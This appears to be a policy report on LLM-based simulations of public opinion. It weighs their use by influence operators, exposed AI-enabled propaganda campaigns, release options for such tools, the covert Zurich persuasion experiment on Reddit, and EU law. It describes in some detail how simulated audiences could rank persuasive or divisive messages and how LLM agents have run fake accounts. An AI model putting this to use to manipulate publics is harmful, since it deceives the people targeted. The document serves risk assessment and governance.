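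Yayboke presents simulation as a safeguard because agents could simulate thousands of possible outcomes to reduce the risk to civilians. But the same simulations could also show which message would have the most influence. He gives no evidence that such forecasts would be accurate. He is chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, a company whose name suggests a commercial interest in the field.

*Culturally Aligned Validated Population Simulation for Credible Deterrence in the Information Environment*, Volkova's abstract for the MODSIM 2026 conference, describes a research system for defence planners. The planner sets a goal and an audience, and the system generates messages and tests them on simulated individuals, communities and populations. It then measures changes in opinion, emotion and sharing so that the planner can refine the strategy. To support the US Indo-Pacific Command, Volkova's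 team trained agents on public data from the Philippines, China and Taiwan.

Volkova presents the system mainly as a way to counter hostile narratives, but in the abstract she also proposes using it to test "cognitive warfare strategies" before deployment. She describes validating it with posts about Russia and Ukraine on Telegram, X and the Russian network VK. Training on a community's apparent preferences brought simulated replies closer to real posts, but the validation did not test whether the messages would persuade anyone. The abstract describes the system and its intended users but gives no example of a command using it in a real campaign.

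People without a military budget can try MiroFish, a free, open-source program in which language-model agents discuss a written brief over many rounds before the program produces a forecast. Someone could use it to rehearse how a public might react to a statement. For the independent test in WPP's *MiroFish*, a data scientist at the advertising group gave the program a different task, which was to predict whether the American S&P 500 share index would rise or fall that day and which five of its shares would gain most.

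The tester got only one complete run, on 14 May 2026. MiroFish and a language model given the same brief in a single request both predicted that the index would fall, but it rose by 0.77%. Neither named any of the five best shares. MiroFish's choices finished at the 96th, 71st, 47th, 29th and 16th percentiles, an average of about 52, which is what random picks would tend to produce. The comparison was imperfect because MiroFish seems to have run on a lighter version of the model.

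The MiroFish test used one day of share prices, so it provides almost no evidence about how well the program forecasts public anger. It provides more evidence about who could use the program. The runs cost about a dollar, but getting the program to work took days of debugging, and it produced about 25 agents when the tester wanted 100. A small group could afford MiroFish, but there is no good evidence yet that the group would learn anything it couldn't learn from a chatbot.

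### What exposed operations did in 2026

No public case shows a simulator of public response guiding a covert influence operation. The operations that investigators exposed in 2026 used AI to write and translate text, impersonate people and run accounts.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and employed local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In these, they claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile.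 At least one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

This operation is classed as a forged announcement in the table of interventions. It worked because the operators understood an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians and found schools that would trust an official-looking request. A simulator might have suggested using the quarrel, but it could not have identified which schools would trust the request.

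The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Their social-media comments drew few likes or replies (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI found that planted stories generally reached more people than fake accounts did. Getting published was the hard part for these operators, and AI helped by making their English good enough for editors. The Russian campaign Storm-1516 got around the same obstacle by paying influencers.

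The Russians also took credit in their reports for events they had not caused. Operators who need to impress their superiors might welcome a simulator that forecasts large effects, whether or not it is accurate, so demand for simulators could grow faster than their usefulness. This is speculation, but it is consistent with the exaggeration OpenAI found.

A separate New York Times investigation, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), found more automation. Groups in Iran, China and Israel used openly available Chinese models to build agents that created fake accounts, wrote posts and coordinated their messages with little human help. US officials and researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and two Israeli ones to private companies, and called the campaigns crude. The Iranian accounts posed as Americans in major cities and attracted nearly 80,000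 followers, which is the audience assumed for the covert operator in the calculation above. Some followers may have been fake, and many may never have seen the posts.

One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, ran accounts that both supported and opposed Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an election. Its co-founder told the Times that this was defensive research. According to *NYT*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, he said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 worked and that the agents had little success in raising engagement. Testing messages on real voters is the main alternative to using a simulator. A company with 1,000 working accounts can do this whatever its purpose, and real voters are a better guide than simulated ones.

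The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody uses simulators this way. OpenAI sees what people do with its own products, but an operator could run IntervenSim's small model on a private computer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that operators may use different AI models at different points in their work. Platforms see the posts an operation publishes but not the drafts it rejected, so a campaign that used a simulator to choose its stories might look the same from outside as one that relied on a skilled editor.

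Operators of influence campaigns already ask AI for strategic help. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. An operator who already does this could easily ask a chatbot how Americans would react to a story, though running a full simulation would take more work.

### Whether better choices would change many minds

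The danger also depends on how much a well-chosen message can influence people. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, says influence campaigns can now be developed and delivered with unprecedented efficiency, speed and scale. These gains don't show that the campaigns persuade people. DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but says questions remain about whether they influence public opinion.

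He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, make the boldest claim for a large effect. They argue that AI agents make steering public belief an engineering problem, because an operator can set the agents' number, timing, opinions and style of argument. To support this, they simulated discussions among 200 language-model agents based on Reddit users. They then added 80 agents that always argued against the initial majority, and compared the results after 50 rounds.

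| Topic | Position the 80 agents argued for | Users holding it without them | Users holding it with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | in favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The shifts could outlast the campaign. When the researchers removed the agents after 30 rounds of the abortion discussion, opposition was still 5.5 percentage points higher at the end. Removing them after ten rounds left an increase of only one point. If real people behaved like this, a platform that took a few weeks to find a network of fake accounts might remove it too late to prevent a lasting shift in opinion.

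But the simulated users are language models, which tend to shift their stated opinions more readily than people do. The 80 agents also made up 29% of the participants, a share that no known campaign has approached on a large platform. In the same abortion discussion, adding 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect.

The results are also hard to use for planning, so "programmable" is too strong a word. He et al. attribute the differences between topics to the strength of the initial consensus, which they call weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. But without the extra agents, 89.4% of the simulated users ended up in favour of capitalism and only 79.5% in favour of feminism, so the larger majority was easier to break. In another test, a single agent whose posts everyone could see raised opposition among 50 users from 10.4% to 42.9%, a larger effect than 80 agents had among 200 users.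 The researchers warn that a strategy may succeed in one community and backfire in another, and that campaign design still relies on trial and error.

This dispute is about σ in the earlier formula. If every message has almost no effect on beliefs, the effects can't differ much, so σ is close to zero. Even a perfect simulator would then gain its user almost nothing, because improving a simulator raises *r* but doesn't change σ. On present evidence, a simulator is more likely to help a covert operator choose a story that people will talk about than one they will believe, because false stories have produced brief but measurable increases in searches and discussion.

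## Deciding what to publish and who gets access

The developers of a simulator can control who gets it, though not how easily people change their minds. They give up most of that control when they publish, because nobody can take back a paper, a prompt or a program once other people have copied it.

### What researchers do now

Researchers in this field tend to describe the danger of misuse and then publish much as they would have anyway. In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that IntervenSim could help someone manipulate public attention. They say their own goal is scientific analysis, but they propose no safeguard against this use. Their only condition on release appears separately, under data and privacy. They want any future release of data, prompts or code to protect privacy, obey the platforms' rules and follow responsible disclosure practice, although the paper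 already includes their main prompts in the next appendix.

Responsible disclosure, a practice from computer security, means telling a product's maker about a flaw privately and allowing time to fix it before publishing. This works badly for most of IntervenSim's findings, because nobody can fix the public's reaction to an announcement. It would work if a simulation exposed a weakness that a platform could fix, such as a feed that buries corrections.

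In their audit of simulated Reddit users, Zhang, Shan and colleagues say they release nothing "optimized for persuasion beyond the auditing pipeline itself". That exception is large, because they link to a public code repository and print the instructions a language model follows to rewrite a message to win over a particular user. The instructions forbid false claims and manipulation, but anyone can delete those lines.

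*Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the widest gap between what its ethics section recommends and how the work was released. It describes a method meant to make simulated survey respondents less alike. The method computes a list of numbers for each trait, such as a religion or a level of education, and adds it to the language model's internal state while the model answers. Wang and colleagues warn that synthetic publics could be used for propaganda, and they call for access control, transparency reports and audits of how people use such agents. Yet they have put their code and data online for anyone to download. They may have meant those safeguards for whoever deploys the method, but they can't audit what a stranger does with a downloaded copy.

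*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* contains the frankest account of misuse. Schwager, Münker and colleagues explain that an attacker could scrape someone's public posts and imitate that person convincingly from as few as five to ten examples, or could reverse the paper's profiling method to write messages for a chosen group. They add that the people whose posts they used never agreed to let a model imitate them. They don't propose a remedy for either problem.

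Zhang, Ai and colleagues, who developed OpenSim, encourage ethical review, transparency and privacy safeguards in real-world applications, but don't say who should carry out the review. Olejnik and colleagues present IO Factory as a tool for defensive research. Their paper sets out the ten phases of a campaign, what the operators may do in each, and the formula that changes civilians' beliefs. They hope to turn the system into shared research infrastructure, with common scenarios and reporting rules, but their plans don't cover who could join. Who can join matters more for IO Factory than for the other systems, because it simulates the propagandists as well as the public.

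### Choosing item by item

A developer can release some parts of the work and withhold others. The paper, prompts, code, fitted models, event data and what-if results differ in how much they help other researchers and how much they help misusers.

Withholding the paper would have the greatest drawbacks, because nobody outside the team could criticise the method and platforms would not learn what such a tool can do. It would also do little to prevent misuse, since political consultants had the basic idea in 1959.

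The **prompts** are worth publishing because they let readers see what the agents were told. In IntervenSim, the crowd agents' instructions already contain some of the paper's conclusions. Every source agent, even one that represents a newspaper or an independent opinion leader, is told to manage the flow of public information, and one of its options is to guide the public towards "official narratives". Readers who had only the description of the method would probably have imagined a more independent press.

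A misuser gains little from hand-written prompts, because a competent person could write replacements in an afternoon. But a developer has good reason to withhold a prompt that a search program has tuned against real people's reactions, because it contains the results of all the trials used to tune it.

Publishing the **code** would settle questions that the papers leave open, such as whether IntervenSim received the real dates of interventions when it achieved its 9.63% error, and whether the wrong sign in Qasmi and colleagues' opinion formula is only a misprint. Without the code, other researchers have to guess, and a failed replication may only mean that they guessed wrong. Withholding the code would delay a misuser, perhaps by some weeks. Withholding only the search function would delay them even less, because a short program can replace it.

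A **fitted model** is one that its developers have adjusted to match human behaviour. Its value to a misuser depends on how hard the fitting was. Wang and colleagues used KL divergence to measure the gap between simulated and real survey answers. With one small model, the gap was 1.39 under simple prompting and 0.48 under their full method. It rose to 0.97 when they removed the numbers representing people's demographic traits, so these numbers account for just over half of the improvement. But withholding them would achieve little, because Wang and colleagues derived them from the language model's own answers to invented questions, and anyone with a single high-end graphics processor could do the same.

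A model trained on a platform's private records is much harder to reproduce than one trained on public data, so withholding it does more to hinder misuse. Withholding it also prevents other researchers from rerunning the published experiments, unless the developers give them another way to use the model. Training on individuals' records adds a privacy risk, because a language model can sometimes repeat text from its training data.

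**Event data** is the most important material for independent validation. Zhang, Ai and colleagues assembled 1,205,150 records of posts and other interactions for OpenSim, grouped into 59 cases, with the timing of seven kinds of intervention. These include official notices, corrections, bot activity and "throttling", in which a platform quietly limits a story's reach. Other researchers could use such data to test whether a simulator predicts the response to real interventions, but someone running an influence operation could use it to study how the public reacted to bots.

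Privacy is the more immediate problem with such data, since anyone who pastes an anonymised post into a search engine may find its author. Developers can publish daily totals and the shares of positive and negative posts, and give the texts only to researchers who sign an agreement. The totals are enough to check a forecast of views, but researchers need the texts to check whether the developers classified opinions correctly.

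**What-if results** are easy to overlook as a risk because using them takes no technical skill. One of the OpenSim cases began when a tourist in Guilin complained about dirty seats at a concert and the official tourism account blocked the tourist. The public stayed mostly negative after the official response, both in reality and in the simulation. When the researchers instead simulated a response that unblocked the tourist and reported on cleaning inspections, the negative share fell substantially, a result any press office could learn from.

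The same case study covers bots that promoted a positive view. The simulation reproduced the real shift from mostly negative to mostly positive attitudes. When neutral, factual messages replaced the promotion, simulated attitudes ended up mostly neutral. A propagandist could read this as evidence that bots work, although it is a single case and the comparison exists only in the simulator. But withholding the result would also keep platforms from learning about a possible threat. A better compromise is to publish general findings like this one and withhold any ranking of the most damaging plans for an ongoing dispute.

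### Stages, tiers and servers

Developers have several ways to share an item without giving it to everyone at once. One is staged release, and the best-known example is OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In February 2019 the company published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the pauses gave people time to study the risks and benefits of each version before the next came out. It reports no strong evidence of misuse by the time of the final release. AI companies still use a form of this method when they let selected testers try a model before the public can.

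Releasing simulators in stages by model size makes little sense, because small language models already run them well. Developers could instead release the forecaster first, then the ability to insert interventions, and the search function last. But pausing between stages is useful only if someone is looking for misuse, and a covert campaign might leave no sign that it used a simulator. The developers should therefore decide in advance what evidence would stop the next stage, because otherwise they will treat a lack of reported misuse as permission to continue.

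Tiered access gives different groups different permissions at the same time. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents reproduced their subjects' survey answers 85% as accurately as the subjects themselves did two weeks later. Such an agent could reveal things its subject told only the interviewer, so Park and colleagues planned two tiers of access and a log of how people use the agents. The public would get combined answers to a fixed set of tasks, while researchers who passed a review could put new questions to individual agents.

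The same division would suit a simulated public. Anyone could see the forecasts for a standard set of past events, and approved researchers could enter new events or ask about small groups. The logs would help the developers spot a user who tries hundreds of messages on one ethnic minority. The developers would have to protect the logs, because they would also contain a health agency's unreleased draft statements.

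Under hosted access, the model stays on the developers' server, and users send it requests and receive the results. IntervenSim itself uses GPT-4o this way. The host can limit or refuse requests and close accounts, none of which is possible with a downloaded copy. However, researchers depend on the host. If it stops paying for the server, or replaces the model without keeping the old version, nobody can repeat the published experiments. A host should therefore deposit a frozen copy of the model with an archive that can take over hosting it.

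The best-known precedent for review before publication comes from biology. In December 2011 a US biosecurity board recommended that two journals leave out key details from papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers revised the papers, the board changed its advice in March 2012, and both papers appeared later that year. In machine learning, the NeurIPS conference began asking authors in 2020 to discuss the wider effects of their work, and it sends some submissions to ethics reviewers.

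A conference review often comes too late to make a difference, because researchers commonly post their papers online before submitting them. The university or the funder therefore has to review the work before the first public draft. Reviewers need to see the prompts, the data and the full list of what-if results, since the appendix could contain a ranked list of ways to start a panic without the ethics paragraph mentioning it.

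### Could a misuser simply rebuild it?

Restricting access to a simulator may seem pointless if anyone can rebuild it from public parts. IntervenSim's main language model is free to download, and its opinion formulas are decades old. Olejnik and colleagues built IO Factory on the open OASIS platform and ran it with Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Schwager, Münker and colleagues trained their models on a single graphics processor and warn that people with few resources could do the same. An AI coding agent could probably write most of the code for such a simulator from the published description.

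Other people can rebuild a model before its developer finishes a staged release, as happened with GPT-2. In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full model, two recent computer science graduates published their own version of the same size. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

The objection is more persuasive about software than about accuracy. Someone who rebuilds IntervenSim will get plausible curves, but without data on real events and interventions, they won't know whether those curves are right for the public in question. Developers should therefore focus on protecting whatever depends on human responses that are hard to collect, and not worry much about the rest.

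Withholding a fitted model would mainly hinder outsiders, such as a foreign operator or a small group. It would barely slow down a government that already has the platforms' records.

Delaying publication can also help if defenders use the time. Suppose a platform needs three months to fix a weakness revealed by a simulation, and a misuser needs two months to rebuild the simulator. Publishing the finding immediately would leave the platform exposed for a month. A one-month delay would close that gap, while a year's delay would add no further protection and would keep the finding from other researchers for longer.

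### The Zurich experiment

Restrictions on release don't protect the people researchers test their methods on. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give credit to anyone who changes it. The team posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the team first used another model to infer the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

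The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its users did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers nevertheless told the model that the users had given informed consent. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it.

An ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. The researchers later moved from arguments based on general values to personalised ones, and nobody stopped them. The moderators also complained that the researchers had not gone back to the committee before making this change.

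Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher and said its committee would review such studies more strictly, which would include consulting online communities beforehand. The researchers decided not to publish.

That decision came too late to protect anyone. A draft had already circulated whose main claim was that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. Other researchers can't properly check that claim without a full publication, but it could still encourage anyone planning a campaign. If the committee had been able to insist on its conditions, the users would have been spared and the results might have been publishable.

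The developers of simulators face a similar temptation, because the best test of a predicted effect is a real intervention, but they have alternatives. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on the forum's users. Developers can also recruit volunteers for a survey experiment, or compare their forecasts with the public's responses to statements that an agency was going to make anyway.

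### A worked release decision

Suppose a university team has built a simulator of how one country's public reacts to food and medicine scares. Its search function can try all 525 plans that schedule two interventions within a single week, and rank them by any measure the user chooses. The team trained the simulator's language model on answers from 20,000 people in its own survey experiments. All these figures are invented.

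In tests, predicted and real effects of messages correlate at 0.40 with the trained model and at 0.25 with an ordinary one. A foreign operator's own guesses correlate at 0.20. If the operator chooses the best of ten messages and reaches 2 million people, the formula for extra people persuaded, with the same spread of effects as before, gives these results:

| What the team releases | Correlation | Extra people persuaded |
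|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0 |
| Code with an ordinary model | 0.25 | 770 |
| Code with the trained model | 0.40 | 3,080 |

Withholding the trained model removes three-quarters of the operator's gain. Removing the search function from the public code would make little difference to anyone who can program, but it would deter people who can't, and researchers don't need the function for most purposes.

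The team therefore runs the trained model on a server and allows unlimited repeats of the published what-if runs but only five new plans per event. The limits differ because a researcher checking ten published runs needs to repeat each of them perhaps 30 times, while an operator looking for a plan needs to try many different ones on the same event.

If the plans' real effects follow a normal distribution, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.1 for the highest of 35 and about 3 for the highest of 525. So the limit removes about 45% of the gain from searching all 35 one-intervention plans, and about 60% of the gain from searching all 525 two-intervention plans. This assumes the user picks the five plans at random. A user with good intuition would lose less, and one with several accounts could evade the limit, so the team has to check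 who its users are.

The search found that a particular kind of false accusation, made soon after an official statement, divides the simulated public more than any other plan. The health agency could prepare by having evidence ready to publish alongside its statements. This result needs separate treatment, so the team tells the agency and the main platforms privately, gives them 90 days, and then publishes the general finding without the accusation's wording or exact timing.

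| Item | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | publish, including failed tests | others need to judge the claims |
| Prompts | publish, except any tuned on human responses | they reveal built-in conclusions |
| Simulator code | publish with an ordinary model | a misuser could rebuild it anyway |
| Search function | give to approved researchers | a weak barrier, but a cheap one |
| Trained model | keep on the server, with a frozen copy in an archive | it provides most of the operator's gain |
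| Survey answers | publish averages, and share individual answers under agreement | participants' privacy |
| Event data | publish daily totals, and share texts under agreement | authors' privacy |
| What-if results | publish, but delay and generalise the most damaging one | the agency can prepare for it |

The team should also write down what would change these decisions. If another group publishes a model that ranks messages equally well, keeping the team's model on a server no longer withholds much from anyone, and the team should release it if participants' privacy allows. If outside tests show that the ordinary model correlates at 0.35 instead of 0.25, the public code already gives the operator three-quarters of the possible gain. The team can't withdraw that code once it is public, so it should have someone outside the project repeat the test that produced the 0.25 figure before publishing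 anything.

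## Conditions for use by governments, platforms and campaigns

A health agency with a simulator must still decide whether it may act on the results. Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using simulated populations to inform policy. These would apply even to an accurate model, because an agency can end up using a forecast to settle a question on which the people affected should have a say.

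### The three preconditions

Luo and colleagues' first precondition is that nobody should treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical outputs. Suppose past records show that immigrant parents rarely phone the school after a food scare. A simulator built on those records will forecast that they are unconcerned, but the phone line may operate only in a language they don't speak. Once such a forecast is in an official file, developers may adjust later models to match it. Luo and colleagues would therefore require developers to involve the group in producing the data, check the model against the group's own experience and disclose what the model can't capture. Developers who can't do this should leave the group out and say so prominently in the policy record.

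They also oppose simulating people without their participation. Parents would need to help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions about behaviour before anyone built the model. They would also need to receive the results in plain language and have a formal chance to dispute them before the results informed a recommendation.

The last precondition is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated the model. Whoever commissioned the simulation should not control the validation, and people affected by the decision need a formal way to challenge it. Luo and colleagues point out that American anti-discrimination law depends on tracing a decision to an identifiable actor, which is very hard when the important choices are hidden inside a model.

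Two of these demands need adjusting. Luo and colleagues count any disagreement between the model and a community's account as a failure of the model, but people often misjudge their own behaviour. If parents say they would ignore a rumour and then share it, a model would have been right to predict that they would share it. It is better to treat a disagreement as a reason to collect more evidence. Participation also takes weeks, while a correction may have to go out within hours. An agency could set up a panel of parents in advance for foreseeable emergencies, but in an unforeseen one it should probably do without the simulator.

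### A sample report

Luo and colleagues want developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports" and update them as people use the simulator in new ways. The first six questions below paraphrase theirs. The last two are added here because they cover information that the accountability precondition requires but their list omits. The answers describe an invented case in which a rumour claims that two pupils have died from the spoiled pork, and a health agency has six drafts of a correction.

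| Question | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Who built the simulation? | A university team, using a language model from an outside company. |
| How did they build it, and whom did they consult? | They used survey answers from 4,000 parents. A panel of 30 parents helped choose the outcomes, and added one that the team had missed: whether parents know which symptoms to look for. |
| How did they validate it, and why was that enough? | Another university compared its forecasts with survey experiments on 40 earlier corrections. Predicted and real effects correlated at 0.4, and the real effects were about half as large. This is enough to shortlist drafts, but not to decide whether to publish one. Too few recently arrived families took part, so the forecasts don't apply to them. |
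| Who should interpret the results? | The agency's survey researcher, a doctor and two members of the parents' panel. |
| How should they use the results? | To cut six drafts to two, which 300 parents will compare in an online survey the same day. Nobody may use a forecast to delay the correction. |
| How have people used it before, and with what success? | Twice. In a milk recall, it ranked the better draft first. It forecast that a rumour about tap water would fade in two days, but the rumour lasted nine. |
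| Who commissioned it, and who makes the decision? | The head of communications commissioned it. The chief medical officer chooses the draft. |
| How can people challenge its use? | Through the complaints office, which must reply within ten working days and can order a new test. |

The tap-water entry may be the most useful, because it would warn an official tempted to wait for the pork rumour to fade. The agency could publish most of the report before any emergency and add the details of this correction afterwards, so the report need not delay the statement.

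### Who would follow the rules

The proposal binds only people willing to follow it. An agency could hold one meeting with parents and report that it had consulted them, and a covert operator would not publish a report.

Luo and colleagues argue that even voluntary guidelines can shape common practice for these simulators, because they have few developers and users. They expect governments to adopt the simulators slowly, since policymaking depends on trust and elected officials fear blame for decisions that voters can trace to them. They cite a poll in which only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively. Developers also have a selfish reason to be careful, because one visible failure could discredit the whole method. Luo and colleagues note that public support for nuclear power took more than forty years to recover after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

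This is plausible for universities and national agencies, which share conferences, funders and reputations, but less convincing elsewhere. Local authorities in China already buy software to monitor public opinion, anyone can download MiroFish, and Luo and colleagues mention a growing commercial market in synthetic audiences. A covert operator also has no public reputation to lose if a forecast fails. The preconditions might hinder such an operator indirectly, because a developer who has to record every use has a reason to refuse anonymous customers, as under tiered access. But they are mainly useful for preventing honest mistakes and making open misuse easier to challenge.

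### Letting officials question the simulation

Luo and colleagues worry that officials who can't question a model will defer to it. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator designed to be questioned. It simulates 12,278 agents evacuating an outdoor graduation ceremony. A language model decides where each agent wants to go and records the reason, while a conventional program moves the agents and simulates how the danger spreads. The language model reconsiders an agent's choice only when the agent's situation changes, for example after a new announcement, so most rounds take about a second.

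Planners can reword the announcement, move police officers or block an exit while the simulation is running. They can click on an agent to read its reasons, or interview it. They can go back to an earlier moment, change something and compare the two outcomes. A press office could use the same design to stop the pork simulation on day three, read why some simulated parents distrust the authority, and start a second run from that point with a different statement.

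Li and colleagues tested WhatIf with five emergency planners from the university team that had helped them design it. Working individually, the planners made 259 interventions in 14 simulations. One planner noticed that agents who needed a ramp were crossing the whole stadium to reach one, even with a gunman present. The team had not raised this problem in its earlier discussion exercises.

The planners also found faults in the simulation. When a gunman attacked, agents stood in orderly groups instead of scattering. One planner interviewed the agents and discovered that they were trying to reach a group decision before moving, which she thought unrealistic. Another planner found the agents' answers too similar.

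The discovery about the ramp is useful even if the agents are unrealistic, because anyone can check it against a plan of the stadium. A simulation of the pork story might similarly show that the agency had scheduled its correction for after parents collected their children, or published it in only one language. A forecast that parents will forgive the authority after an apology can't be checked this way.

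Inspecting individual agents can also mislead, because a moving account from an invented parent could win an argument without being evidence about any real one. Li and colleagues report that stories about particular agents would persuade co-workers more than statistics would. A language model also writes the reasons an agent gives, which may not explain what produced its choice. Li and colleagues say that WhatIf does not provide calibrated forecasts or final recommendations. They also did not compare it with an ordinary discussion exercise, so the planners might have found the ramp problem without a simulator.

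### Synthetic voters

Political parties have long used focus groups, in which a moderator discusses an issue or slogan with perhaps six to ten voters. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a party may simulate such a group, starting with the group's purpose. A party that wants to learn how people form political views in conversation must use real people, because simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority opinions.

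Simulation is more suitable for comparing messages that the party has already written. How closely the simulated voters must be tied to real ones depends on the damage a wrong result could do:

| Use of the result | What the party needs |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | a chatbot playing invented voters, or a simulation built on voter data |
| Reversible decisions, such as scheduling | a simulation built on voter data, preferably corrected with input from real people |
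| Paid advertising or targeting | a simulation corrected with input from real people, followed by a test on real voters |

The middle row is less clear than it looks because Novelli and colleagues' general rule allows a simulation built on voter data, but in their own example such a simulation is "no longer sufficient" and a party at this level has to hold live focus groups. A cautious party would follow the example, in which simulated voters engage most with one message but real voters respond more strongly to another. The campaign is invented, so the example illustrates the danger but doesn't show how often it occurs.

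Simulations are also so cheap that a faction within a party can keep running them until one supports its favourite policy, which Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping". If each simulation has a one-in-five chance of wrongly favouring the policy, the chance that at least one of ten independent simulations does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. To prevent this, Novelli and colleagues propose that the party document each simulation and have a different team from the one that commissioned it interpret the results. Another group within the party could demand further simulations or a human focus group, and an outside auditor would examine high-stakes uses. The documentation would have to include every run, or the faction could leave out those that didn't support its policy.

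They would prohibit three uses however accurate the simulation is:

- simulating another party's voters in order to design attacks
- using simulated voters to adjust messages meant to reduce turnout in a chosen group
- improving disinformation by testing it on simulated focus groups

Novelli and colleagues admit that these bans are "not self-enforcing". The ban on designing attacks is also hard to apply, because parties legitimately try to win over their rivals' voters, often by criticising those rivals. A party could describe a simulation used to design an attack as outreach. The other two bans have clearer boundaries, since they depend on whether the aim is to stop people voting or to deceive them.

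Novelli and colleagues also say that parties should never present simulated findings to outsiders as real public opinion. News outlets need the same rule. In March 2026, Axios cited a figure on how many people trust their doctors and nurses. The figure came from Aaru, a New York company that surveys AI-generated people, but the article did not at first disclose this, according to the New Statesman (2026).

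In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, fears that if leaders learn the public mood from AI and repeat it to the public, the artificial version will help create the real one. Research on agenda-setting makes this plausible, since people learn partly from the news which issues matter. But she also says campaigns never had access to true public opinion, because human focus groups left out both the poor and the rich. A party should therefore compare a simulation with the flawed research it would otherwise use.

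### What existing law covers

A law can regulate the simulator itself or what people do with its forecasts. The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. All of these conditions must be met, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban does not require an intention to manipulate.

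A simulator that only advises an official probably falls outside this ban, because it has no contact with the public. If the official uses the forecast to write a misleading statement by hand, the deception comes from a person. The ban would much more plausibly cover an AI system that posted the statement through fake citizen accounts, provided that significant harm was likely.

*Article 2* of the Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Testing before a system reaches the market or enters service is exempt too, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. A university can therefore build and study IntervenSim without following the Act, but a health agency that used it to plan announcements could not rely on the research exemption. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would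 cover a simulator built only for military psychological operations.

Losing the research exemption would change little unless the simulator counted as "high-risk", which brings much stricter duties. That category includes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, but only if people are directly exposed to the output. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, draft European Commission guidelines treat a chatbot that promotes a candidate and a system that targets political adverts as high-risk, but not a tool that generates campaign material. A simulated focus group would therefore probably not count as high-risk, since voters never see its output. The European Partnership for Democracy wants the category to include voter analysis that feeds directly into attempts to influence voters, which would close much of this gap.

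On migration, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) leave out one of Luo and colleagues' main worries, harm to a whole group. They classify a system as high-risk if it scores the risk posed by an individual traveller, but not if it forecasts migration trends without identifying anyone. By that reasoning, a government could simulate how an immigrant community would respond to harsher deportation raids without triggering the rule on individual risk scores.

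The Commission expects to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026. The high-risk rules for elections and migration will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services pose to elections and public debate, among other things. In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of such risks around Romania's presidential election. *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections* records that the case covered the manipulation of TikTok's recommendations by coordinated fake activity, as well as the platform's policies on political advertising. A platform that used PolicySim to redesign its recommendations would still have to assess the new design's effects on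 real users, even if the design did well in the simulator.

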